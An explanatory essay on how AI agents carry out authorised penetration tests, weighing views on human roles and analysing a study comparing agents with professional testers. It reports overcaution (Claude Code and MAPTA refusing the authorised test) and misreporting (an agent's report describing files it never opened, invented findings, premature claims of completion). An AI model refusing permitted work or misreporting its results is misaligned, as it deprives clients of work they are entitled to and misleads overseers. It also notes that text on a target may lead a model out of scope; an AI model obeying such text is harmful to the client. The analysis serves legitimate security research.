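# Which parts of a penetration test still need people, and how to divide the work with AI agents

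## What a penetration test involves and how an AI agent carries one out

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on an organisation's systems that ends in a report of weaknesses and how to fix them. Banks, hospitals, software companies and government departments hire specialist firms or employ their own testers to find ways in before criminals use them. The testers use the same tools and techniques as real intruders, but with permission. The client agrees beforehand which systems they may touch and what they may do there, and this agreement is called the scope of the test.

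AI agents now do much of the work in a penetration test. An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop, reads the results and chooses its next step. Practitioners disagree about how much work this leaves for people, and the disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what a test involves.

### What the client buys

In a penetration test, the client buys an attack kept within scope, evidence of which weaknesses an intruder could really use, a judgement of how much each one matters to the organisation, and advice on fixing them.

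Three other services resemble a penetration test. A vulnerability scan automatically checks for signs of known weaknesses. According to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, a scanner looks only for the possible existence of a weakness, while a penetration test exploits the weakness to confirm it. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for each valid weakness they report, usually with far higher rewards for critical ones. A red-team exercise imitates an adversary with a particular goal, largely to find out whether the defenders notice and respond. The financial sector has a similar exercise, the threat-led penetration test, which imitates a particular real attacker against live systems.

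### The stages of a test

NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with a loop from attack back to discovery. Testers usually split discovery and attack into smaller stages, which makes sense because each stage involves different decisions.

A penetration test starts with scoping, which is mostly negotiation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves the firms that test government departments and critical infrastructure. Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), the scoping meeting has to include the people who own the risk, technical staff who know where the organisation's network ends, and an accredited team leader. The team leader decides what testing would give a full picture, and together they settle which threats matter and how long the work should take. If the client wants a test that will not help, the firm has to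 explain why it will not help and record its advice in the report. If the client excludes a critical system for fear of an outage, the testers look for indirect evidence, such as whether its software version has known weaknesses. Scoping also fixes what the testers know at the start. In black-box testing they have access only to the running system, while in grey-box testing they also get some inside information, such as source code.

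During reconnaissance, the testers map the network by finding out which machines respond and which services and versions each one runs. On a large network, this produces far more information than anyone can follow up. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had human testers and agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each person had up to ten hours, or at most four and a half seconds per machine. The main decision at this stage is therefore what to investigate further.

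Testers next search for weaknesses by comparing what they have mapped with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. Scanners do the database comparison quickly. NIST notes that people working by hand are much slower but can find new or obscure weaknesses that scanners miss. One example is a business-logic flaw, where working functions let somebody break a rule specific to that application or business. The tester has to decide how much time to spend on each suspected weakness.

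During exploitation, the tester tries to use a suspected weakness to confirm that it is real. A failed attempt may show that the reported weakness does not exist (a false positive). Exploitation can also do harm, because the target is often a live system with customers on it. Experienced testers can reduce that risk but not remove it, so they decide whether to make the attempt, when to make it, and how much proof is enough. For example, reading one customer record usually proves access as well as copying the whole database would.

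A first success seldom gives the testers what a real attacker would want, so they seek higher privileges on the same machine or use it to reach others. This often takes an exploit chain, which uses several weaknesses in sequence to reach a goal that none of them gives alone. Each new foothold reveals more machines, so the testers loop back to discovery, as in NIST's scheme. The tester has to choose between deepening the current foothold and returning to earlier leads, and has to notice when a newly reachable system is outside the scope.

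The client receives a report of the weaknesses found. Testers under the NCSC scheme rate each one high, medium, low or informational, and must base the rating on its score on a public severity scale, the harm to this particular client and the defences already in place. The same outdated program can therefore be rated differently on an isolated printer than on a payments server. For each weakness, the report must recommend a fix that suits the client, plus an alternative where the full repair would take too long. Firms may use scanners freely to widen coverage, but relying heavily on the results without enough interpretation fails the standard. A named team leader must sign the report.

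### The parts of an agent

A language model alone only produces text. To make it an agent, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory, sub-agents and instructions. The scaffold can be small. The simplest agent built for *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) had two tools, one for running a command and one for running a short program, and instructions on its task, its limits and when to give up. At each turn, the model writes a request, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to a record, and the model reads the record before writing its next request.

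Here is an invented example on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks.

| Step | Action | Result | Effect on the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent asks which services a machine offers | File transfer, remote login and a website | Three leads go on the to-do list |
| 2 | It checks whether the file-transfer service admits visitors without an account | It does | This lead moves to the top |
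| 3 | It lists the files on view | A price list and a staff rota | The agent drafts a finding: an internal document is open to anyone |
| 4 | A second agent, given only the draft, repeats the visit | The same files appear | The finding goes into the report |

Nobody fixed step 3 in advance. If the machine had offered only a website, the agent would have taken a different step. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, propose a measure of how much a system's steps depend on what it observes, α = I(P; O) / H(P). H(P) is the uncertainty in the plan, meaning how much the sequence of steps varies across runs, and I(P; O) is the part of that uncertainty removed by knowing what the system observed. A program that always runs the same three scanners in the same order has an α of zero by definition, however capable its model, because its steps never vary. A system whose observations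 fully determine its steps scores one. A high α doesn't distinguish an agent from an old-fashioned scanner with enough if-then branches, which also chooses its steps from what it observes but cannot take a step that its programmers never wrote down.

An AI agent can lose evidence during a penetration test because its model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and tool output fills it quickly. Noumi and colleagues work through a case with a window of 200,000 tokens, of which fixed instructions take up 12,000. If each phase of a test adds 28,000 tokens of output, the remaining 188,000 hold fewer than seven phases. After that, the earliest evidence drops out without any signal to the model. They encountered this problem in their own system, whose final report contradicted evidence the system had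 recorded earlier and described files it had never opened.

The proposed remedy is to give each phase to a short-lived sub-agent that passes only a summary to the agent planning the test. With summaries of 1,500 tokens, the same context window holds about 125 phases, almost nineteen times as many, whereas doubling the window would only double the number. These figures come from a calculation that uses assumed sizes and doesn't account for the loss of details that the sub-agent omits from its summary.

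ARTEMIS, the scaffold that Lin and colleagues built for their university network, combines these parts. A supervising agent keeps notes and a to-do list and starts sub-agents, of which up to eight ran at once. Another module writes instructions for each sub-agent's task. If the supervisor decides it has finished before time runs out, the scaffold summarises the session, clears the memory and starts again, which let ARTEMIS run for 16 hours. A separate triage module checks that each proposed finding is a plausible weakness, in scope and not a duplicate, then tries to reproduce it. If a finding passes both steps, the module assigns a severity and writes it up. Otherwise, the finding goes back to the supervisor with the reason it failed.

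An instruction to stay in scope is only more text for the model to read, and text on the target system may lead the model out of scope. Noumi and colleagues therefore argue that ordinary, predictable software has to check each request from the model to its tools against the scope before the request runs.

The benefit of this engineering depends on the task. Bouchari and colleagues tested three designs on 30 capture-the-flag web puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small application to recover a hidden string. The string is an oracle, a check that reliably shows whether an attack succeeded. The first design was a single agent. The second added an evaluator that could send back a proposed action before it ran, and the third also added a planner. With OpenAI's GPT-5, each design solved 19 puzzles at least once in three attempts. The number solved on all three attempts rose from 12 with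 the first design to 14 with the second and 16 with the third, and the average cost fell from 90 cents to 59 cents a puzzle. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, also solved 19, with one attempt at each puzzle. The single agent solved nine with the older GPT-4.1.

On small, self-contained targets, then, the model seems to determine how much an agent can do, and the structure around it mostly makes the results more consistent. The models date from 2025, so the totals are weak evidence about today's agents. The structure matters more on a sprawling network. GPT-5 beat half of the ten professionals on the university network when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but only two when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

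### From adviser to operator

Automation in penetration testing is much older than language models. Scanners have long checked systems against rules and databases that people maintain. Researchers later turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and used it mostly to find routes through simulated networks. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (Curtis and Eisty, 2025) reviews 58 studies, largely from that period. Of the 54 it assigns to a stage of the test, 42 used reinforcement learning. Four of the 58 used language models. Most of the research was on discovery and exploitation. Only seven papers covered preparation and five covered reporting, the two stages in which testers have to work with the client.

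Language models were first used in penetration testing as advisers. In *PentestGPT* (2023), Deng, Liu and colleagues tested the chatbots of the day on 13 practice machines, whose solutions they had divided into 182 sub-tasks. The models could not run anything, so certified testers typed in their suggestions and reported the results. GPT-4 completed 95 of the sub-tasks. The models failed most often because, as the conversation grew, they lost track of earlier results and kept pursuing whatever had come up last. The researchers then built a tool, also called PentestGPT, that split the work among three modules. One kept a tree of completed and remaining tasks, much as a lead tester would, another turned the chosen task into detailed steps, and the third condensed the output. The tool completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone.

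A person still ran every step, and some of the skill in those early successes was human, though nobody had measured how much. In the first experiment, Deng and colleagues told their testers to follow the model's instructions exactly, even when they were wrong, but others using the finished tool had no such rule. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) cites a public demonstration in which the human operator worked out, without the model's help, that a firewall was making a tool fail.

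*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces four steps across 81 papers, each a response to the limits of the one before. The first models only gave advice and needed a person to act on it, so researchers gave models direct access to tools. Single agents then struggled to handle their own records, which led researchers to build teams of agents. Those teams knew only techniques that human testers had already demonstrated, so since 2025 developers have trained models on rewards that a computer can verify, such as a captured flag. The limit now is the cost of training, because successful attacks are rare and each attempt needs a fresh target.

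Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, describe the same change from the human side, as a move from carrying out the test to supervising it. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, a company that develops such agents, and their title shows that they expect the trend to lead to superintelligence. But other developments also show the shift towards supervision. By January 2026, PentestGPT had become an agent that runs its own tools. The same year, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security standards, issued one for platforms that conduct tests autonomously. It has 173 requirements, including 26 on keeping to scope and 19 on human oversight.

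Agents can now operate the tools, so the open question is at which stages a person still adds skill, information or authority. A tester may have the skill to see a route that the agent misses. In the cyber range example, the agent found a staff rota on an open server but could not tell from the machine whether the rota was meant to be private, which is information that someone at the client would have. If the server had been live, someone with authority would have had to approve the access beforehand and take responsibility if the service went down.

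## Three views of what people are still needed for

Practitioners hold three main views of what a client still needs people for. On the skill view, people are needed because they understand the business they are testing, which agents do not. On the replacement view, agents are gaining that understanding and human-led testing is coming to an end. On the authority view, a person has to permit the attack and answer for it, however good the agent becomes. Most people who argue for one of these views sell something that would be in more demand if that view were true.

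### The skill view

*The Cartographer's Advantage* (van der Baan, 2026) makes the fullest case for human skill. Van der Baan writes for NCC Group, a large security consultancy that sells human testing. He begins with a tester who spent three days on an online shop. Automated tools had found nothing serious, but the checkout felt wrong to her and she kept going back to it. She discovered that a coupon, applied at one point in an abandoned purchase, gave a 15% discount that compounded. Three teams had built the shopping cart over four years, and nobody had tested how their assumptions fitted together.

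Van der Baan argues that a language model learns from records of past weaknesses and finds new ones where they resemble those records. A business-logic flaw depends on the rules of one organisation, so no record of it exists. In his view, an agent will therefore miss it, and so will a larger model trained on more records. He applies the same argument to exploit chains nobody has imagined, to new classes of weakness, and to judging how much a weakness matters to a particular client, which a standard severity score does not measure.

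Pentest, a British testing firm, draws the same conclusion in *Mind the AI Gap*. The company uses and praises AI tools, but it argues that they will never find business-logic flaws, however mature they become, because they don't understand how a client's business works. It calls this a structural limitation.

The argument does not establish anything that strong. A particular flaw may be unique, but it usually belongs to a known type. Pentest's own examples include a discount code that works repeatedly and an employee who can approve their own expenses, both of which an experienced tester would recognise. An agent could know the type from its training and learn the particular rule by exploring the application, much as a tester new to the client does. Van der Baan considers this reply and answers that an agent reasoning about a new application still uses techniques it learned from old ones,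 and that real novelty takes someone "embedded in the world", with something at stake. But human testers also learn their techniques from old cases, and he does not explain how having something at stake helps someone find a flaw.

A client could also tell the agent its rules. Pentest replies that a team able to describe its rules that well has already identified the risk, and the agent is only working through the team's checklist. That argument confuses knowing a rule with knowing that the software breaks it. Some companies know that staff shouldn't approve their own expenses but don't know that their system lets them. Pentest's argument is stronger for rules that nobody has written down, such as an informal workaround that became standard practice. A human tester might hear about that from staff.

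Synack, which sells both an AI agent called Sara and the work of more than 1,500 human researchers, makes a more cautious claim. *Why the Future of Pentesting Needs Humans and Agentic AI Working Together* gives the example of a bank customer who starts a transfer, cancels it at the right moment and spends the same money twice. Every step looks legitimate, so a tester has to know what the bank assumed would happen. Synack says that models "aren't there yet". On another page, Pentest similarly says that no model has "yet" replicated human testers' grasp of context. Both claims are about current agents, so experiments can test them, and the results may change with each new model.

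Synack sells both AI agents and the work of human researchers, and its chief executive, Jay Kaplan, makes claims that help to sell each in TechRadar's *The next evolution of the penetration test must include agentic AI*. He warns that frontier models "can chain low-impact findings into business-logic exploits", but later reserves business-logic abuse for senior researchers because, he says, a model can't reason its way to such chains.

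Another argument for skill is that it is needed to set priorities. Shaun Peapell, a vice president at Rootshell Security, which sells testing led by people and assisted by AI, writes in *Human-led, AI-assisted testing* that finding vulnerabilities has never been the hard part. Most organisations already have more scanner output than they can deal with, and they struggle to tell which weaknesses an attacker could really use and which can wait. Better agents would make this worse by adding findings. This is a good argument against an agent that only produces lists. It is weaker against one that tries each attack and reports only those that work, although the question of how much each one matters to the client remains.

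ZeroThreat, which sells an AI testing engine, gives an example in *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting* (2026) of missing context that greater intelligence would not make up for. An agent finds that one customer organisation can see another's orders. Some products allow this deliberately, for instance so that auditors can work across accounts. The agent can try every combination of user and record, which people do badly, but the application may not contain the policy it would need to judge whether the access is a flaw.

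But a human tester would also lack this information and would have to ask the client, and an agent could ask the same question. ZeroThreat's argument therefore shows that somebody who knows the business has to take part in the test, but not that this person has to be a skilled attacker.

Chris Wallis, who runs the security company Intruder, says in teiss' *AI and the future of pentesting* that removing the human from a penetration test leaves "a very smart scan". His remark is about what to call the service, and the client still has to decide whether such a scan would be enough.

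### The replacement view

The case for replacement starts with the faults of human testing. A writer who had compared many AI testing tools with human testers describes them in a 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. Firms charge consultancy rates for six to ten days of work plus the report, and a client may wait up to six weeks for a test to start. Two people who test the same application often return with completely different findings. A tester who finds little may exaggerate trivial problems so that the client has something to fix, which the writer calls "pen tester syndrome". Where developers change the software every day, the report is out of date almost as soon as it arrives.

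According to the writer, AI tools did the same tests much faster, with equal or better accuracy, and a client could run them almost continuously. The tools have problems with mobile apps, and they sometimes report weaknesses that do not exist. It will also be years before clients accept, and compliance rules allow, a report with no human tester behind it. The writer expects these obstacles to be temporary and concludes that human penetration testing has reached "the beginning of the end".

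The piece gives no figures for these comparisons, and two of its complaints about people, cost and inconsistency, also apply to agents. The writer says some commercial tools are so expensive that a client could employ its own testing team for the same money. The writer also expects human bias to disappear entirely, but agents vary from run to run, as the single agent did on Bouchari and colleagues' puzzles. A client can run an agent several times to even this out, but that costs several times as much.

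The argument from frequency is stronger, because it does not require the agent to be as good as a person. If the software changes daily, a mediocre test this morning may catch a flaw that did not exist when an excellent test was done last spring. Camerlynck, writing for Aikido, a company that sells AI tests, makes the same case in *Manual vs. Automated Pentesting* and calls manual testing "inconsistent, slow, and expensive". The venture capital firm a16z also makes it, describing current practice as testing a few times a year and hoping that little changes in between.

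In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, gives a reason to expect agents to take over. He is writing about the search for unknown weaknesses in software, which is only part of a penetration test. He argues that the strongest models have already learned how large bodies of code fit together, along with every documented class of bug. To find a vulnerability, a researcher looks for those classes of bug in a program and works out whether an attacker could reach and use the weak spot. Each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, so an agent can check its own results, and it never gets bored. Ptacek cites Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who had Claude search software for vulnerabilities and then check its own reports, nearly all of which held up.

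Ptacek and van der Baan agree that agents match patterns. Van der Baan thinks this limits what they can find, while Ptacek thinks pattern matching is most of the job. He estimates that researchers have spent 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on enormous jigsaw puzzles, and says his own most effective findings "tended to be the boring ones". He also thinks much of the world's software has been safe only because there were too few skilled attackers to bother with it, a shortage that agents would end.

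He allows one possible exception, for people at the very top of the field. The best vulnerability researcher he knows told him that agents will produce variations on well-documented themes but may not be able to rediscover the many techniques that have never been written down. Ptacek has less to gain than most people in this debate, since he is predicting the end of a craft he loves. But Anthropic, whose results he relies on, sells the model that produced them.

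Testing firms' files may already contain some techniques that were never written up. Louis Nyffenegger, who runs the training company PentesterLab (2026), says small consultancies may hold years of recorded traffic and notes from real tests, including ideas that led nowhere. He thinks this could be the best training data in the field. If he is right, some of the firms that say agents can't learn their skill have the data to teach them. But they may not be free to use it. Richard Hanstock, a barrister who advises cybersecurity and AI companies, warns that findings from one client reveal that client's weaknesses, and that a firm might train an agent on them and then use it to test a competitor.

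XBOW, which sells autonomous penetration tests, disputes the claim that agents cannot learn a business's rules (Muñoz, 2026, *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*). Its agents first log in as ordinary users in different roles, without attacking anything, and write down what each role can normally do. When another agent later finds something suspicious, a checking agent compares it with those notes. Muñoz says his team once spent about an hour reading public documents and asking around before they were reasonably confident that an interface returning more data than expected was a flaw. An agent can repeat that sort of reasoning across hundreds of functions. However, the method shows what the application allows in ordinary use, which is not always what the business intends. If everyone can see the salary records by clicking a menu, an agent may record that as normal.

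XBOW's agent also improves when other companies release better models. XBOW (2026) says that switching to GPT-5 alone more than doubled the agent's performance, and that Claude Opus 4.6 added more. Newer models have since replaced both. But in 2025, when the agent led the rankings on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, XBOW's founder said that it had not fully replaced people (CyberScoop, *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*).

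Nyffenegger explains why companies with similar technology make such different predictions. He guesses that automating the first 80% of a test may be fairly easy, and that each further step gets harder because the remaining work is more ambiguous. Investors in an AI start-up expect it to grow without hiring a tester for every new group of customers, so it has to automate the difficult remainder. A small consultancy can leave that part to its staff and still become much more profitable. The start-up therefore has a reason to say full autonomy is close, while the consultancy has a reason to say it is far away. Nyffenegger's company sells training to human testers, who would have less reason to buy it if the start-ups were right.

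### The authority view

Even if an agent found every weakness and never reported a false one, a penetration test would still need people. The client would have to permit the attack, and an agent cannot consent on the client's behalf. Somebody would also have to answer for the damage if, for example, a hospital's booking system went down, and somebody would have to vouch for the report to a regulator or an insurer. An agent has no money or professional standing to lose, so nobody could hold it to account for either.

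Hanstock makes the legal part of this argument. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, much depends on whether the person who causes a computer to act has authorisation, and Parliament wrote the Act with human decisions in mind. An agent chooses its targets and techniques as it goes, and no reported British case settles whether a client's permission covers choices the agent made itself. Some firms now write contracts saying it does, but no court has tested them. Hanstock asks his clients whether, after a harmful action, they could prove on whose behalf and under what authority the agent was acting.

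CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits testing firms, comes closest to holding the authority view as a whole. On its *AI in Penetration Testing* page, it warns that "capability without accountability creates risk". In March, Simpson (2026) quoted its chief product officer, Sebastian Madden, as saying that AI should strengthen professionals "without diluting accountability". Senior practitioners at a CREST discussion in Abu Dhabi worried about weak audit trails and unclear liability, and one said, "The AI guard rail is me" (Jones, 2026, in *CREST Research*).

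However, CREST's reasons are mixed. The practitioners also complained of uneven output, invented findings and the work of checking them, and better agents would resolve these quality problems. Jones describes testing as led by people "for now", which suggests Jones doesn't think accountability alone makes people necessary. CREST also has its own interest here. It certifies that firms are accountable, and since July it has offered accreditation for their use of AI, as a later announcement by Simpson explains.

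Governments and testing companies already act on parts of the authority view. The NCSC requires a signature on the report and expects an accountable team leader to be contactable throughout the testing. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, Kaplan writes that agents cannot provide independent assurance without human validation. Even XBOW accepts much of the argument, and recommends in *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* that an agent should have to stop for human approval before higher-risk steps such as raising its privileges or touching production systems.

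The authority view may still leave very little work for people. A client needs somebody to answer for the test, but one executive could answer for a thousand tests without taking part in any. Hanstock mentions Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 as a possible model. When a car's self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and liability falls on the company that put the vehicle on the road. A similar law for testing would keep people in authority without any human testers.

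However, a signature means little if the person signing cannot judge the work. ZeroThreat says that a tired developer clicking "approve" at two in the morning during a test is not a control. Similarly, whoever vouches for a report has to understand enough to notice when it is wrong, or rely on somebody who does. Authority therefore requires some skill, though perhaps much less than carrying out the attack takes.

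### What buyers say they want

Synack and Cobalt have paid for much of the polling on how much autonomy buyers want. Both companies sell a combination of people and machines (Cobalt's testing is led by people and supported by AI), so their surveys are best read as opinion gathered by interested parties.

In March, Synack published *95% of Enterprises Prioritize Pentesting* (2026), a survey it commissioned from the research firm Omdia of 200 security leaders at US companies with at least 1,000 employees. Of those leaders, 64% preferred agents that lead the test under human oversight, and only 22% wanted full autonomy. Many expected a bigger change than they preferred. Agents would displace traditional testing completely or significantly, according to 49%, and one in four expected to test only with agents within three years, according to Synack's *The New Standard*.

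The same survey found that organisations already using agents were 1.6 times as likely as those still piloting them to consider human oversight a permanent requirement. Synack interprets this as a sign that they have a mature understanding of where human expertise is essential, which is the skill view. But organisations that had fully deployed agents were 2.2 times as likely to express complete trust in them. Buyers who trust an agent completely and still want a person in charge fit the authority view at least as well as the skill view.

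Reporting trust in a survey also doesn't commit leaders to relying much on agents. In the Omdia survey, 87% of leaders reported high or complete trust in agents. Four months later, Synack asked 97 security leaders about their practice for *Research Shows 95% of Security Teams Discover High or Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), and 79% said they would not act on an AI finding until a person had validated it. The samples differ, so the two figures don't show that leaders changed their minds.

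Cobalt surveyed about 450 security professionals in 2025 and again in 2026, and the results suggest growing caution about AI. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% to 9%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*, and 47% now prefer a hybrid approach. OODA Loop's *AI Decline?* describes the same drop as one in organisations willing to rely on AI. If that is right, confidence changed more than practice did. In addition, 78% said fully automated scanning tools had missed critical weaknesses, but some of them may have meant older scanners that are not agents.

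Cobalt also sponsored a May 2026 Omdia survey of 400 professionals in North America, reported in *Majority of Security Leaders Say Traditional Pentesting Can’t Keep Pace*. Of those surveyed, 94% thought it important to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must direct, approve or check some of what the agent does. People with very different views could agree to that, because it covers both running each step by hand and glancing at the final report. More usefully, 60% expected their analysts to move from carrying out the work to supervising it.

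CREST surveyed 62 penetration testing providers in 19 countries. Of these, 69% used AI somewhere in their testing, but only 9% reported autonomous testing by agents. CREST published the results in March 2026, so they predate the strongest current models.

### Where the views part

The three views can overlap. Someone could believe both that agents will soon find every weakness and that a person must sign for each test. Most of the disagreement is about five questions.

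1. Can agents choose where to look? Van der Baan's tester found the coupon flaw because she kept returning to a checkout that felt wrong. Ptacek thinks that choosing will matter less, because attackers with cheap agents will "just aim at everything". That depends on the price of an agent's attention, and on whether an agent that has looked everywhere can tell which places deserve a second look.

2. Can they infer a business's rules? Pentest says that they cannot, while Muñoz says that they can learn them by watching how an application normally behaves. The useful test is an application whose rules nobody has explained to the agent. It should count the legitimate features that the agent reports as flaws as well as the flaws that it finds.

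3. Can they invent attacks? Here van der Baan expects agents to be confined to variations on what they have seen. Ptacek half agrees, but thinks that variations are nearly all a client or a criminal needs. They differ most over long exploit chains, where every step may be familiar and only the combination is new.

4. How far can a client trust an agent's report? Synack wants a person to validate findings before the client sees them, whereas Carlini's results suggest that a second run of the agent can do much of the checking. CREST wants a professional to sign off in either case. Checking reported weaknesses does nothing about those that the agent missed, and Pentest warns that a clean automated report can give a client confidence it has not earned.

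5. Who decides what an agent may do on a live system? Hanstock observes that a human tester who sees a system struggling will slow down by instinct, while an agent needs limits that somebody has set beforehand. Better agents may learn that caution. They would still need somebody to accept the risk of an outage on behalf of the people who depend on the system.

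## Choosing where to look and when to go deeper: people and agents on the same network

Van der Baan's tester found the coupon flaw because she decided to spend three days on one checkout. Much of a penetration test consists of decisions like that, since nobody has time to examine everything closely. The best evidence on how agents make them comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared ten professionals with ARTEMIS and several other agents on a university network in 2025. They presented the study in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

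### Ten people, several agents, 8,000 machines

The network belongs to Stanford's computer science department, according to *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, an account by Gray Swan, the company where some of the researchers work. Most of its machines run Unix, with a few Windows computers and some connected devices. The university already scanned it every month for known weaknesses and set deadlines for fixing them. Lin and colleagues added nothing to the network, so the testers were looking for weaknesses that real intruders could have used.

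Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for ten hours within four days. People and agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine, with an ordinary student's access rights. One version of ARTEMIS ran on GPT-5 throughout. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 for its sub-agents and rotated five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisor, so that each restart would bring a somewhat different approach. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

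The other agents did badly. Claude Code and a research agent called MAPTA refused the task, and another, Incalmo, got stuck in reconnaissance. Codex judged the task complete after less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent, also a research agent, stopped just short of two hours. Both stopped far too early for a network of this size, and they mostly reported the sort of thing a scanner finds. ARTEMIS kept going because of its restarts.

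The ten people found 49 distinct, valid weaknesses, and each found at least one critical weakness that gave control of a system. Most testers found the same two weaknesses, but almost every other weakness was found by only one or two people. The most productive testers reported 13 each, so a client who hired only one of them would have learned of about a quarter of the group's findings. This supports the complaint in Infosecurity Magazine that two testers often return with different findings, at least on a network too large for one person to cover.

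Agents vary in a similar way from run to run. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, tested three agents on three practice applications in which security researchers had catalogued 108 weaknesses. No combination of agent and model found every weakness in one run. Pooling three runs of Strix, an open-source testing agent, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled the share of known weaknesses found, and the reports stayed fairly accurate. Pooling runs of PentAGI, another open-source agent, on the same model added so many false positives that the combined result scored lower than the average single run on a measure that favours accuracy over coverage.

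A clean report from one tester or one run is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The remedy is to test again, which costs more with people because a second tester costs as much as the first, while a second agent run adds only model fees and the time to check its findings.

### What the scores reward

Lin and colleagues gave every valid finding a score for complexity and a weight for severity, and added them all up:

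total score = sum over findings of (complexity + severity weight)

The severity weight, modeled on bug bounties, is 8 for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. Complexity combines how hard the weakness is to detect and how hard it is to exploit, each rated from 1 to 10. If the tester exploited the weakness, complexity is the sum of the two ratings. If the tester only confirmed that it existed, complexity is the detection rating minus a fifth of the exploitation rating.

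For example, an outdated server might score 2 for detection because a scanner can spot it, and 5 for exploitation because it is moderately hard to break into. A tester who breaks in earns 7 points for complexity, while one who confirms the weakness without exploiting it earns 2 − 1 = 1.

The table gives a selection of the results, using Lin and colleagues' numbering of the testers.

| Participant | Findings reported | Share valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
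| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Tester 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Tester 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Tester 8 | 4 | 100% | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Tester 7 | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

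The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall. Testers 1 and 2 beat it on complexity, and only Tester 4 beat it on severity. It finished 5.2 points ahead of Tester 2, less than the value of one critical finding. The GPT-5 version finished 0.2 points ahead of Tester 8. Each agent ran only once and there were only ten human testers, so the order could easily have come out differently. Tester 1 had also scouted the public part of the network before the official start, so some of Tester 1's lead came from extra time.

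Tester 4's rank depends heavily on the scoring formula. Their findings had the highest total severity, and most were outdated programs with publicly known flaws, apparently confirmed but not exploited. Many clients would want that list. If confirming a weakness earned as much as exploiting it, Tester 4 would rank first, Tester 1 second and ARTEMIS third, based on the findings Lin and colleagues published. ARTEMIS stays near the top under either rule, so the formula is a smaller concern than the number of runs.

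The published list also shows that most of the weaknesses were easy to detect once somebody looked in the right place. Only one valid finding scored above 4 out of 10 for detection difficulty, and a 4 means public tools or some careful manual work would reveal the weakness. The testers differed mainly in which machines they examined and how far they went afterwards. The results provide good evidence about searching a large network but little about hard exploits.

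The agent's cost advantage is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 is for the GPT-5 version, and the version that came second cost $59. At those rates, ten hours cost about $180 and $590 in model fees, while each tester received $2,000. The $60 figure is based on an average American salary, so it leaves out what a consultancy charges on top. The model fees don't cover the people who watched the agents throughout.

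### Covering ground and digging in

People and agents followed much the same routine of scanning, choosing a target, probing it, exploiting it and starting again. ARTEMIS had an advantage when a scan produced several leads, because it could give each one to a sub-agent. Tester 2 found a directory server, which holds an organisation's accounts and contact details, and noted that it might be worth investigating later, but never went back. ARTEMIS followed up the same kind of lead immediately and found that the directory was open to anyone.

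ARTEMIS was worse at deciding when to pursue a weakness further. The best human testers tended to use a first weakness to get further into the system, while ARTEMIS usually reported what it had found and moved on. On a device called TinyPilot, which lets an administrator control a computer from a web browser, it reported a minor configuration fault but missed that anyone could take over the machine.

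The agent's instructions may explain some of this. Lin and colleagues told the agents to find, exploit and log every weakness they could. They told the people to do whatever would give a client the best value, and suggested giving priority to severe weaknesses. An agent that logs a small flaw and looks for the next one is roughly following its instructions. The study didn't test the agent with the people's instructions, so we can't tell how much of its behaviour came from the model's judgement and how much from the instructions.

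### Four weaknesses and twenty attempts

ARTEMIS missed four weaknesses that people found. One let anyone send properly signed email through a university server, and another exposed users' login details through a web page. A third let an attacker plant a script that ran when someone viewed a profile. The last was the open console on TinyPilot. Judging by the list of findings, Tester 2 found all four and still finished behind ARTEMIS.

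Lin and colleagues sent the GPT-5 version back to look for each weakness at five levels of hint, the vaguest of which identified only the machine. The agent had up to two hours per attempt, succeeded in 8 of 20, and found each weakness at least once. They concluded that failing to recognise the signs of a weakness held the agent back more than technical execution did.

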